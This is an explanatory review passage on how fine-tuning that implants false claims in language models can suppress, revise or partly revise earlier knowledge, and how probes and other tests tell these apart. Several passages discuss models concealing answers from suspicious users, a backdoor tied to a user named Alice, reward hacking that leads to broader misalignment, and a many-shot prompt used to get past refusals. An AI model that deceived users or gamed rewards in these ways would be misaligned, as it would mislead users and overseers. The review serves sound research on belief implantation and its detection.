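# Telling suppression, belief revision and in-between belief apart in fine-tuned language models

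## Three readings of a model trained to contradict what it had learned

Developers can change what a language model states by training it further. They do this to update outdated facts or correct mistakes, and researchers sometimes do it to plant a false claim. When the new training contradicts something the model had learned earlier, anyone can check whether its answers have changed, but finding out what happened to the earlier knowledge is much harder. The model may still hold the old answer without giving it, it may have come to believe the new one, or it may be in a mixed state that neither description fits.

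A model that has learned from many recipes that cakes bake at about 350°F (177°C) can be trained further to answer 450°F whenever someone asks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted this false baking tip, among other claims, to measure how deeply such claims take hold. Here 350°F is the original answer, 450°F is the implanted claim, and the model before the new training is the predecessor model. Assertion-level fine-tuning means further training that rewards a model for stating a given claim, whatever else it does or does not change. This makes the result difficult to interpret, because the new answer alone doesn't show what else has changed in the model.

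### How fine-tuning changes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and repeats. After "Bake the cake at", the predecessor model might give "350" a probability of 0.80 and "450" a probability of 0.01. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Pretraining runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a much smaller set of texts chosen for a purpose.

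Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, L = −log p(a | q), where p(a | q) is the probability that the model gives the desired answer a to question q. When "450" has a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. At 0.99 the loss is about 0.01, so there is almost nothing left to reduce.

The model turns the question into final probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in long lists of numbers, called activations, transforms them and passes the result on. Researchers can read these activations and overwrite them while the model runs. The loss, however, depends only on the final probability of "450", not on the activations that produced it, so any internal change that makes "450" probable enough will give a low loss.

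In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) describe three possible effects of fine-tuning. It may leave an old capability in place and add a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper; it may delete the capability; or it may strengthen the use of some other capability. One of their set-ups shows how a wrapper can be mistaken for new learning. They built a model that counts one kind of token in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different kind, using strings in which the two counts always differed by a constant q. The model can get every training example right by counting the old token and adding q, but this method gives wrong answers when the difference changes.

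Fine-tuning usually produced a wrapper in these experiments. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training a few steps further, often brought the old capability back. These results make suppression a serious possibility for the cake model, but not necessarily the most likely one, because the models were small, the tasks artificial and the fine-tuning gentle. *Layer of Truth* (2025) follows models through continued pretraining on corrupted text and reports more varied results. Answers often flip abruptly, and the flips trace back to corruption in the middle layers in some cases and to late-stage erosion in others.

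Models can also give the same false answer but differ internally. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3.6-27B to state false versions of 12 news events. Every copy stated its false version when questioned afterwards. The researchers then applied a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. The true version kept more of its lead over the false one in copies trained on answers written under an order to assert the falsehood. In most copies trained on answers that described a world where the falsehood held, the probe scored the false version higher. Among the copies trained on ordered assertions, those in which the true version kept a larger lead also tended to give more misaligned (harmful or otherwise unwanted) answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation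 of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

### Suppression, belief revision and in-between belief

The word "belief" needs a working definition when applied to a language model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses the plainest one, that a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a similar view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. Slocum and colleagues also look inside the model. They measure belief depth, the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge, by testing whether the model applies the claim to related problems, maintains it when challenged and produces activations like those for true statements.

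In the **suppression** reading, the model still holds the original answer but does not output it. The layers of the cake model would still arrive at 350°F, much as the counting model could still count the old token. Something nearer the output would then replace 350°F with 450°F. Suppression does not require a motive. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers had fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. They think the model is probably executing a trained response to a cue, without trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

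Concealment is the stronger case, in which the model is also disposed to mislead. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to hide or invent facts so that someone holds a belief the model itself considers false. A blocked output may leave a user with such a belief, but the model has not attempted to produce it. Evidence of an attempt has to come from how the behaviour varies. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A cake model engaged in concealment should instead adjust to its audience, for instance by keeping 350°F out of a recipe that a suspicious user will read but using it in a calculation that nobody will check. There is no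 reason to expect that pattern if the output is only blocked.

On the **belief revision** reading, the implanted claim has replaced the original answer throughout the model's processing and behaviour. The model would set an oven to 450°F if asked to write a program to control it, and would defend that figure against objections. It might still remember the old recommendation of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B notes that 350°F is common advice but settles on 450°F. A trace of "350" in the activations is therefore weak evidence against revision unless the model also treats that figure as correct.

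**In-between belief** is a state in which some dispositions fit the implanted claim and others fit the original answer, so that neither belief is plainly present or absent. The idea comes from philosophy, where *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, to look there when thirsty, to draw the obvious conclusions and to feel surprised if there is none. (Researchers can test a language model's behaviour and processing, but they have no agreed test for feelings of surprise.) A person may have only some of these dispositions. In one of the paper's examples, a student named Ellen agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses *anarquista* as masculine. Schwitzgebel holds that once her dispositions are fully described, there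 is no further fact about what she really believes. This conflicts with the common view that a belief is a representation stored in the mind.

A model with an in-between belief is confident of 450°F in some situations and of 350°F in others. This differs from low confidence, where the model would give the two temperatures equal probability whatever the question. Slocum and colleagues found this pattern after training a model to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could also identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

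Schwitzgebel also distinguishes suppression from in-between belief. In his example, Joe knows there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to admit it. Joe still counts as believing the beer is there, because a particular circumstance explains his denial and the rest of his dispositions fit the belief. By the same reasoning, a cake model that answers 450°F to direct questions but uses 350°F in everything else is a case of suppression. The more exceptions there are, and the less any single circumstance explains them, the better the in-between description fits. The boundary is vague, and more testing will not necessarily make it sharper.

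### Two rival explanations

Training may instead have destroyed the original answer without putting anything stable in its place. The model would then reply "450" by reflex to questions like those in its training data, and elsewhere give 375°F, 400°F or a vague remark about following the recipe. The nearest evidence comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests whether the missing information can be recovered from intermediate layers, and concludes that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress it. Destruction therefore looks less common in unlearning, but this may not hold for fine-tuning on a competing answer, which is a different operation.

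The model may also be playing a role specific to one context. *R²A* (2026) summarises the persona selection model, a theory by Marks, Lindsey and Olah that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training and the context together determine which one it expresses. On this account, one character, such as the writer of an eccentric cookbook, might answer 450°F, while the model's usual assistant character would still answer 350°F.

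Role-play can look much like belief. When Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true, it scored well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions about the fact, and did poorly only when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. They then trained a model on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend. The model no longer showed the false belief when that instruction was removed. They suspect that the training changed a role-playing part of the model's processing without affecting its ordinary truth-telling.

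However, the line between playing a role and changing a belief is not always clear. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a series of fictional parts, and telling it that it could stop roleplaying almost always brought back its real identity. When a prompt simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, the new identity was much harder to dislodge. They regard that case as a genuine change of belief.

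### What each reading predicts

Six kinds of test can help decide between these explanations. A truth probe compares the model's activations for "cakes bake at 350°F" with those for the 450°F version. A prefill starts the model's answer with text it must continue, such as "Cakes bake at 350°F because". Rewording includes paraphrasing, translating and changing the question format. Indirect use means a task that depends on the temperature without asking for it, such as the oven program. The main causal intervention is activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another run to see how the output changes. Relearning savings are how much less training a model needs to recover an old answer than a model that never knew it needs to learn it.

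In each row of the table, readings marked with the same symbol (▲ or ■) predict the same result, so that row's test cannot distinguish between them.

| Test | Suppression (blocked output) | Belief revision | In-between belief | Original answer destroyed | Role in one context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | 350°F scores as true ▲ | 450°F scores as true | Varies with layer or wording | Neither clearly scores as true | 350°F scores as true outside the role ▲ |
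| Prefill stating 350°F | Continues with sound reasons ▲ | Turns back to 450°F | Continues in some settings, turns back in others | Continues without consistent reasons | Continues with sound reasons once out of the role ▲ |
| Rewording | 450°F where the block reaches, 350°F elsewhere ▲ | 450°F throughout | 450°F in some forms, 350°F in others ▲ | 450°F in familiar wording, scattered figures elsewhere | 450°F in the role, 350°F elsewhere ▲ |
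| Indirect use | 350°F ▲ | 450°F | 450°F in some tasks, 350°F in others | No consistent figure | 350°F outside the role ▲ |
| Causal intervention | A small change restores 350°F ▲ | No small change restores 350°F ■ | A small change restores 350°F for some questions | No small change restores 350°F ■ | A small change restores 350°F ▲ |
| Relearning 350°F | Large savings ▲ | Small savings ■ | Large savings ▲ | Small savings ■ | Large savings ▲ |

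Suppression and role-play have the same symbol in every row. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask the same question in different settings, since a blocked answer should stay blocked while a role should change with the setting. Concealment has no column because the results it would produce depend on what the model expects. It should look like a blocked output on probes, causal interventions and relearning, which do not depend on the model's choice of words. On the other tests, it can give the same results as belief revision for as long as the model expects someone to read them, so it may never be possible to distinguish the two from behaviour alone.

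The relearning row is the least certain, because a revised model may retain 350°F as common advice. That could speed up relearning even though the model no longer treats the figure as correct.

### Three models for comparison

These results mean little without a comparison, most obviously with the predecessor model, which shows what there was to suppress or revise. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues kept only the 12 of their 20 events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome before fine-tuning. If the cake model's predecessor had wavered between 350°F and 400°F, a weak probe score for 350°F after fine-tuning would not be evidence of revision.

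Fine-tuning leaves marks on a model whether the claims it teaches are true or false. The synthetic documents that Slocum and colleagues used for training contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text, so a probe might detect the effect of those words instead of falsehood. Training another model in the same way on a true claim controls for this. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true facts alongside 20 false ones, so that a probe that only responded to implanted material would misclassify the true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues paired every false dataset with a true one written in the same way. In the cake example, the control would be a second copy of the predecessor, trained on the same kind and amount of text supporting 350°F.

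The most informative comparison, and the hardest to obtain, is with a model that was never trained on the original answer. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, made this comparison for unlearning by using invented facts. The study trained two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on the birth cities of fictional people, and retrained other copies from the same starting point without 48 of those people. To create models in which suppression was certain, Kaleem also froze the lower layers and trained only the upper ones to stop giving the answers, so everything the lower layers had encoded about the cities remained.

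Behaviour did not distinguish the suppressed models from those that had never learned the facts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, direct questions and paraphrases scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Probes, relearning and reading the answer from intermediate layers scored between 0.65 and 1.00. Output probabilities also revealed the suppression, but only when compared with those of the never-taught model. That version of GPT-2 gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, while the two suppressed versions gave it −46 and −28. Never having learned where someone was born would not explain such low probabilities for the true city.

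It is hard to train a capable model that has never read a cake recipe, but researchers can follow Kaleem and use invented facts, first teaching a model an answer and then contradicting it. The comparison model, which never learned the answer, must go through the same contradicting training, because raising the probability of "450" lowers that of "350" in any model, including one with nothing to suppress. A test that works with frozen layers is also validated for only one kind of hiding, as Kaleem acknowledges, and ordinary fine-tuning may hide an answer in some other way.

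## Training the answer and training on documents that assume it

The effect of fine-tuning on a model's original answer depends partly on the training text. In direct assertion training, developers train the model on questions paired with answers that state the implanted claim, such as "What temperature should I bake a cake at?" and "450°F". In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), they train it on thousands of generated articles, manuals and textbook passages that treat the claim as true. Either method can make the model answer 450°F. SDF more strongly encourages the model to use the claim in other contexts, which makes belief revision more likely but does not guarantee it.

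### What each loss rewards

In direct assertion training, the loss depends only on answers to versions of the same question. A model can bring the loss close to zero with a narrow rule that outputs "450" whenever someone asks how hot the oven should be for a cake. The loss doesn't measure whether the model would still use 350°F in another task.

SDF applies the loss to every token in a document. For a document of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

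L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to n.

Few of those tokens are the figure "450". The documents might include an accident report about a burn caused by the fierce heat of a cake oven, a catalogue recommendation for tins that can withstand 500°F, or a short story in which a cook leaves the oven at 350°F and takes out a pale, sunken sponge. A model that treats 450°F as normal can predict all of these passages more accurately. Doubling the probability of each of ten words like "fierce" and "sunken" in a document lowers the loss by 10 × log 2, or about 6.9. Raising the probability of "450" itself from 0.01 to 0.99 lowers it by only about 4.6.

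This is a reason to expect a broader change, but it doesn't prove one. The model could learn a separate association for each kind of text without connecting them. The loss also measures only how well the model predicts the documents, and a model that has learned that texts of this kind give 450°F may predict them just as well as one that has revised its view of baking.

### How the documents are made

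Slocum and colleagues adapted their procedure from Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. It has seven steps.

1. The researchers start from a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It supplies background, supporting reasons and consequences. In the cake example, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add boiling water to the batter.
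2. They reduce this description to a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and expands each type into specific ideas.
4. The language model drafts several documents for each idea, averaging about 500 tokens each.
5. It then criticises and rewrites every draft, removing leftover placeholders and anything that conflicts with the universe context.
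6. The researchers put the same short marker, the document tag, at the start of every document. They leave the tag out of the loss, so the model reads it but does not learn to produce it.
7. They mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts and fine-tune the model on the mixture. They use LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

The universe context is meant to settle awkward consequences of the claim, such as whether the Earth's year changes length if gravity follows an inverse cube law. Because of this context, SDF implants a whole story, including arguments for the claim. When the cake model later gives reasons for 450°F, it may have derived them itself or may be repeating them from its training documents.

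Without the document tag and the web texts, the fine-tuned model tended to bring up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. The tag gives the model a cue for when to expect the topic, so it can learn the content without raising it everywhere. Slocum and colleagues found that this greatly reduced such mentions and did little to weaken belief in the claim, though the mentions remained somewhat more common than in the predecessor model.

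Later work has varied the documents more deliberately. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the generating model wrote documents in six registers and three lengths, and each document stated the fact outright, elaborated on it, assumed it as background or mentioned it in passing. The last two are closest to how people write about things they take for granted.

### The claims and the comparison methods

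Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the claims by how plausible each would seem to the model beforehand. Two of the categories depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Category | Number of claims | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes bake at 450°F | Basic knowledge of the world |
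| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training data |

The model has no original answer to suppress for claims about events after its training cutoff, so success on these claims shows that SDF can teach it new information. Only the other three categories test whether SDF can replace an existing belief, and the cake claim belongs to the hardest of the three.

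How plausible a claim seemed before training was a good predictor of how well training instilled it. The researchers gave the predecessor model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. That probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures of success (r² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the results less well.

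They compared SDF with two other ways of changing what a model asserts. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation), meant to be as convincing as possible, and kept the best one for each claim. Prompting leaves the weights untouched, so the model keeps everything it learned about 350°F. A prompted model is therefore a useful reference case, because any test it passes cannot by itself show that the weights have changed.

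AlphaEdit, the other comparison method, changes the weights directly. It treats a fact as a link between a subject and an object, for example between the ideal temperature for baking a cake and 350°F. To change the object to 450°F, it searches for a layer that holds the link, records the activations for the subject and for the old and new objects, and calculates a change to that layer's weights that connects the subject to the new object. To protect other knowledge, it allows only changes that have no effect on activations collected from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

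In general, prompted models used the claims in tasks but often dropped them when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly even on the tasks, while SDF did well on both except with egregious claims. The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit, which was designed for short links between two things, so the researchers had to cut each universe context into many single-sentence edits. Edits with too little context left the facts unconnected, and edits with too much blurred the activations that AlphaEdit relies on. More rewordings of each edit did not consistently help. The results therefore show that AlphaEdit is a bad way to implant a detailed story, but they don't show how deeply it can change a simple fact.

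### What makes the documents work

If SDF works because it makes the claim useful in many kinds of text, it should work less well when the texts are less varied. Slocum and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. In the least varied condition, they used paraphrases of the universe context instead of documents. As the documents became more varied, answers to direct questions barely changed, but performance on tests that required models to apply the claim improved a great deal.

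This is the best evidence for a difference between learning to state a claim and learning to use it. The paraphrase-trained and document-trained models looked much alike on questions only about baking temperatures. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that, on their strictest test, training on paraphrases of the universe context worked about as well as training on documents, with a million tokens of each. In that test, the model is given the true and false accounts side by side and must choose the more likely one. The two findings are compatible because a model can judge a claim it is shown without applying the claim to anything else.

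The document format matters less than the variety. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on generated conversations in which an assistant supported the false claim, which is the closest of their experiments to direct assertion training. When they applied the loss only to the assistant's replies, as developers normally do, the conversations instilled the claim less effectively than documents did. When they also applied it to the user's messages, the conversations worked as well as documents. But these conversations were long. In one, the assistant recommends 450°F for a baking course and supports this by discussing crusts, rising and caramelisation. A set of bare answers would give the model far less material to connect.

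Question-and-answer training can work better than training on documents for other purposes, such as adding knowledge. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) compared the two formats for teaching an 8-billion-parameter model new material from specialised source documents. When the same model generated both kinds of text, question-and-answer pairs did better than synthetic documents, and the paper recommends combining them. This is evidence against assuming that documents are always the deeper method, but it doesn't show which format is better at replacing an answer the model already has.

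Consistency also mattered. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that were vague and sometimes contradicted the universe context, then had a model revise them with one aim at a time. Making the documents agree with the universe context, or state its content more directly, produced large gains. Making them more realistic helped much less. Revision may not add as much in general. Wang and colleagues first reported that it greatly strengthened belief, then found that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing their drafts. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

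The apparent credibility of the source made almost no difference. Earlier research had suggested that models learn to give more weight to text from reliable-looking sources, so Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and all three versions worked equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, but those rewrites also made the documents more generic, so the cause is hard to identify. When asked, the predecessor model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its answers.

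Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and egregious claims needed more. Repeating a smaller set of documents could replace adding new ones for plausible claims but not for implausible ones. For an egregious claim about programmers, belief on open-ended questions was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents, but 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000.

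The size of the change to the weights did not reliably predict its effects. The usual LoRA matrices had rank 64, so they could alter each layer's output in up to 64 independent directions. Matrices of rank 1 worked much less well after one pass through the documents, but implanted the claims strongly after ten. A small change to the weights therefore does not by itself show that fine-tuning has only added a wrapper to the old answer.

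### Documents that label the claim false

Slocum and colleagues opened every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice reduced the models' belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in other claims, even though the models could identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues followed up this result in *Negation Neglect* (2026), using much more insistent warnings. They invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They generated documents that reported each claim as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end saying that the story was fabricated and nobody should believe it. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions of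 four kinds, some of which tested whether it would stick to the claim under pressure.

Before training, the models' answers fitted the false claims 2.5% of the time on average. Training on the documents with warnings raised this to 88.6%, only slightly below the 92.4% reached by training on the same documents without warnings. Adding further warnings before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim did not prevent the effect. The models could understand the warnings, because the belief rate was only 15.3% when the researchers put the same documents in the prompt instead of training on them.

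Other labels also failed. Using a smaller Qwen model, the researchers marked claims as fiction or as having a 3% probability of being true, but belief rates still rose from 12.0% to above 97% in every case. Corrections that said what actually happened, such as naming the sprinter Noah Lyles as the winner, helped more but still left an average belief rate of 39.9%.

The exception was when the negation was in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief rates were then 0% for one claim and 7% for another. The second claim was that an invented man worked as a dentist. The model trained on its negation denied the claim in open answers but sometimes wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank, because it had learned to associate the word with the man's name. When the researchers excluded words about dentistry from the loss, the rate fell to 1.6%.

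The exception could be due to the position of the word "not", to the surrounding text, which also changed, or to both. In the labelled documents, most of the text still described a world in which Sheeran won, and the model could predict it better by treating the victory as real. For this experiment the researchers generated new documents that discussed the claim as a myth, so the surrounding text also fitted a world in which he lost. The experiment covered only two claims and did not separate these explanations.

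Another experiment shows that the loss alone cannot explain the outcome. The researchers trained a model on heavily labelled documents about a fictional 2015 eruption of Vesuvius, together with answers to 150 questions that kept it from endorsing the claim. The model continued to deny the eruption, yet its loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as when the researchers left out the answers and the model came to assert the claim. When they removed the answers and continued training, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly. They conclude that training is biased towards solutions that treat the claim as true, but they do not explain why.

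Training on the same text can also leave the model's beliefs unchanged, depending on what comes before the text. In a short additional experiment, Mayne and colleagues placed a paragraph describing the claim before each document and left that paragraph out of the loss. The model no longer took up the belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports a similar result from putting each fact in a prompt before the document. At the lowest of three learning rates (which set how far each training step moves the weights), the model asserted a fact only when the prompt contained it. At the two higher rates, the belief spread to conversations without the prompt. A plausible explanation for the unchanged beliefs is that a model can predict the document by copying when the claim is already in its context, so training changes its weights less.

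Copying may also help explain why training with instructions to pretend failed, which Slocum and colleagues attributed to role-play. Those instructions contained the full false account as well as the order to pretend. Copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some of their disclaimers also summarised the false account, and belief in plausible claims survived those disclaimers.

The claims in a fine-tuned model's training data therefore don't reliably show what it believes. A model can learn to assert a claim everywhere from documents that deny it, so a developer who carefully labels false training data may wrongly assume that the model has only learned to recognise the falsehood. Training on conversations that assert a claim can also leave the model's ordinary answers unchanged.

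### Revision or broader assertion training

SDF might be assertion training that covers more contexts. The model would learn to produce the 450°F claim in recipes, reports, conversations and code, rather than only in answer to one kind of question, while still retaining its original answer of 350°F. The ablation on document variety doesn't rule this out, because it shows that varied documents help a model use the claim in new places, but not whether the model retains the original answer.

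Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that the original answer is not merely suppressed at the output. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on false instructions for making several dangerous things, including the poison ricin, then used a prompt containing 400 examples to get past its refusals. If training had simply blocked the true instructions, this prompt might have elicited them, but the model almost always gave the false ones. However, this kind of attack targets refusals, so it might not overcome a different sort of block.

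*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It examines how an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. The experiments involve reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating, for example by exploiting a faulty test instead of solving the problem. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Telling a model during training that the cheating is acceptable largely prevents this, presumably because the cheating then no longer implies anything bad about the model's character.

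The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model appeared to accept this view on tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, and it defended the view in debate. After later training on hackable coding problems, these models ended up more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs on a combined measure of bad behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. If the belief had worked as the explicit instruction did, the training on coding problems should have done little further harm.

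A second set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine whether an act is right. The original model did not make this connection. After learning to cheat, the model trained on these documents did give more consequentialist answers. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF, at the scale they tested, can add a new association more reliably than it can override an old one. They could not determine from behavioural tests which of the two had happened.

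That finding matters for the cake model because 450°F has to override what the model already learned about baking temperatures, but it does not transfer directly. The experiment used one model and one training environment, and the implanted belief was an attitude towards cheating, which probably has many more connections in the model than a baking temperature does. The documents also made the model somewhat more misaligned on one test before any cheating began. A closer equivalent would be to teach the cake model that a new type of oven has a preset "for cakes", then see what temperature it associates with the preset.

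SDF may also change more than the model's view of the trained claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* measures whether models can still tell real things from invented ones, by taking the average probability a model assigns to "real" for 24 real entities and subtracting the average for 24 fictional ones. Models trained by ordinary SDF on a single fact lost much of this ability. A cake model that accepts 450°F might have become less discriminating in general, without having revised its view of baking. Testing it on unrelated falsehoods would help to distinguish the two explanations, since someone who changes their mind about oven temperatures does not normally become less sure that Hogwarts is fictional.

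A model's broad use of the claim doesn't show on its own which explanation is correct, because both predict it. Indirect tasks are most informative when they differ greatly from anything in the training documents. Direct challenges are most informative when the model has to answer objections the documents don't cover. Ordinary truth probes are weaker evidence, because prompted models pass them too. Activation patching and relearning savings are more direct tests of whether the original answer can still be recovered.

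All of these tests are needed whichever training method is used. Smith and colleagues point out that checking whether SDF has worked requires the same techniques as checking any other belief in a language model. They also suspect that a belief's consistency across contexts depends mostly on its content and much less on how the model acquired it. If so, SDF may revise a model's belief about Dustin Johnson's golf career but leave it with a belief about how to bake a cake that varies with context.

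## Reading truth from internal activations

Because fine-tuning changes the cake model's answers directly, researchers also examine the activations that lead to them. They usually train a truth probe on statements known to be true or false, then apply it to the implanted claim.

### Building a truth probe

The first step is to collect statements that are indisputably true or false. Slocum and colleagues built 200 of them from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts companies, artists, plants and other entities into 14 categories. Each item described an entity, offered two categories and ended with an answer choosing one. The statement was true if the chosen category was correct and false otherwise. Because these items don't involve oven temperatures, a probe trained on them can't simply learn to recognise "350", as a probe trained on recipes might.

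Next, the researchers run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer and one token. They normally choose the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. Slocum and colleagues used layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B. Each statement becomes a list of several thousand numbers, h, which the probe converts into a probability that the statement is true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w · h + b.

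The probe computes the score s by multiplying each activation by its own weight, adding up the products and adding a constant b. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. This method is called logistic regression. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, called the truth direction. A statement scores higher the further its activations lie along this direction.

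The last step is to test the probe on new topics, because a probe that has learned only to recognise correct plant categories will fail on statements about cities or translations. Slocum and colleagues checked that their probes also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements before applying them to the implanted claims.

Suppose a probe passes this test and a researcher applies it to the two statements about cakes. The invented scores below show three results that fine-tuning might produce.

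| Model | Score s (and p) for 350°F | Score s (and p) for 450°F | 350°F score minus 450°F score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 2.0 (0.88) | −3.0 (0.05) | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuned, little internal change | 1.8 (0.86) | −2.5 (0.08) | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuned, scores reversed | −1.5 (0.18) | 2.2 (0.90) | −3.7 |
| Fine-tuned, both high | 0.9 (0.71) | 1.1 (0.75) | −0.2 |

If a model asserts 450°F but shows little internal change, that is consistent with suppression, while reversed scores are consistent with belief revision. If both statements score as true, the model may hold an in-between belief, or the probe may have lost its calibration. For example, if fine-tuning added 4 to every score, the predecessor's 2.0 and −3.0 would become 6.0 and 1.0. Both statements would then count as true, but the difference between their scores would still be 5.0, so the difference is a safer measure than either score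 alone. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports differences because its probe, trained on plain text, had a different baseline on text formatted as a chat.

### Standard and adversarial probes on implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probes on the edited model's own activations. For each multiple-choice question about an implanted claim, they scored two versions, one ending with the original answer and one with the implanted answer. They counted a question towards belief only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false.

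By this measure, SDF succeeded in most domains but failed on the most egregious claims. Prompting also succeeded in most domains, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. Reversed scores therefore reflect how the model represents a statement in its current context, and cannot establish that the original answer is gone. In a follow-up, the researchers told the models that they had been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. This reduced the probe's belief measure much more for prompted models than for SDF models, so the probe distinguishes the two methods better when combined with such a challenge.

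When the researchers replaced the multiple-choice items with ordinary chat exchanges, the probes gave more moderate results for both methods. But the probes also misclassified many statements in the unedited model, so the change is probably due more to the probes than to the implanted claims.

The second, stricter experiment tested whether implanted claims could score as true on an ordinary probe but still differ from real knowledge in some other way. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained an adversarial probe on layer 15 to separate true from false across 59 of these 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. During training, they labeled every implanted falsehood "false", so the probe could use any feature that the implanted falsehoods shared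 and that the implanted truths and the ordinary facts lacked.

These probes detected most of the false claims, including most of those implanted by SDF. They missed all the SDF claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Only the three misses about earlier events are evidence for revision, because the model had no original answer about the later events to revise. The result covers only linear probes at one layer of a small model, so a more complex classifier, or one at another layer, might still find a difference.

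The cake claim belongs to the egregious category, which the probes detected, but they may have detected surprise rather than disbelief. The model could represent 450°F as surprising but correct, just as most people who learn that a day on Venus lasts longer than its year accept the fact and still find it odd.

Slocum and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They compared an adversarial probe's direction with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable parts. One group of features responded to things described as normal or conventional and pushed the score towards "true". That fits the unusual number of surprise words in the synthetic documents. Features that pushed the score towards "false" responded to false statements or to impossible "what if" scenarios, such as hitting a baseball thrown at nearly the speed of light. A model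 that represents 450°F like one of those scenarios may be closer to pretending than to believing. Because the adversarial probe combines these signals in one score, we can't tell from the score which of them made a particular claim look false.

When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probes detected more of the pre-cutoff claims but still missed some. SDF evidently leaves traces unrelated to whether a claim is true.

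### Other properties a probe may track

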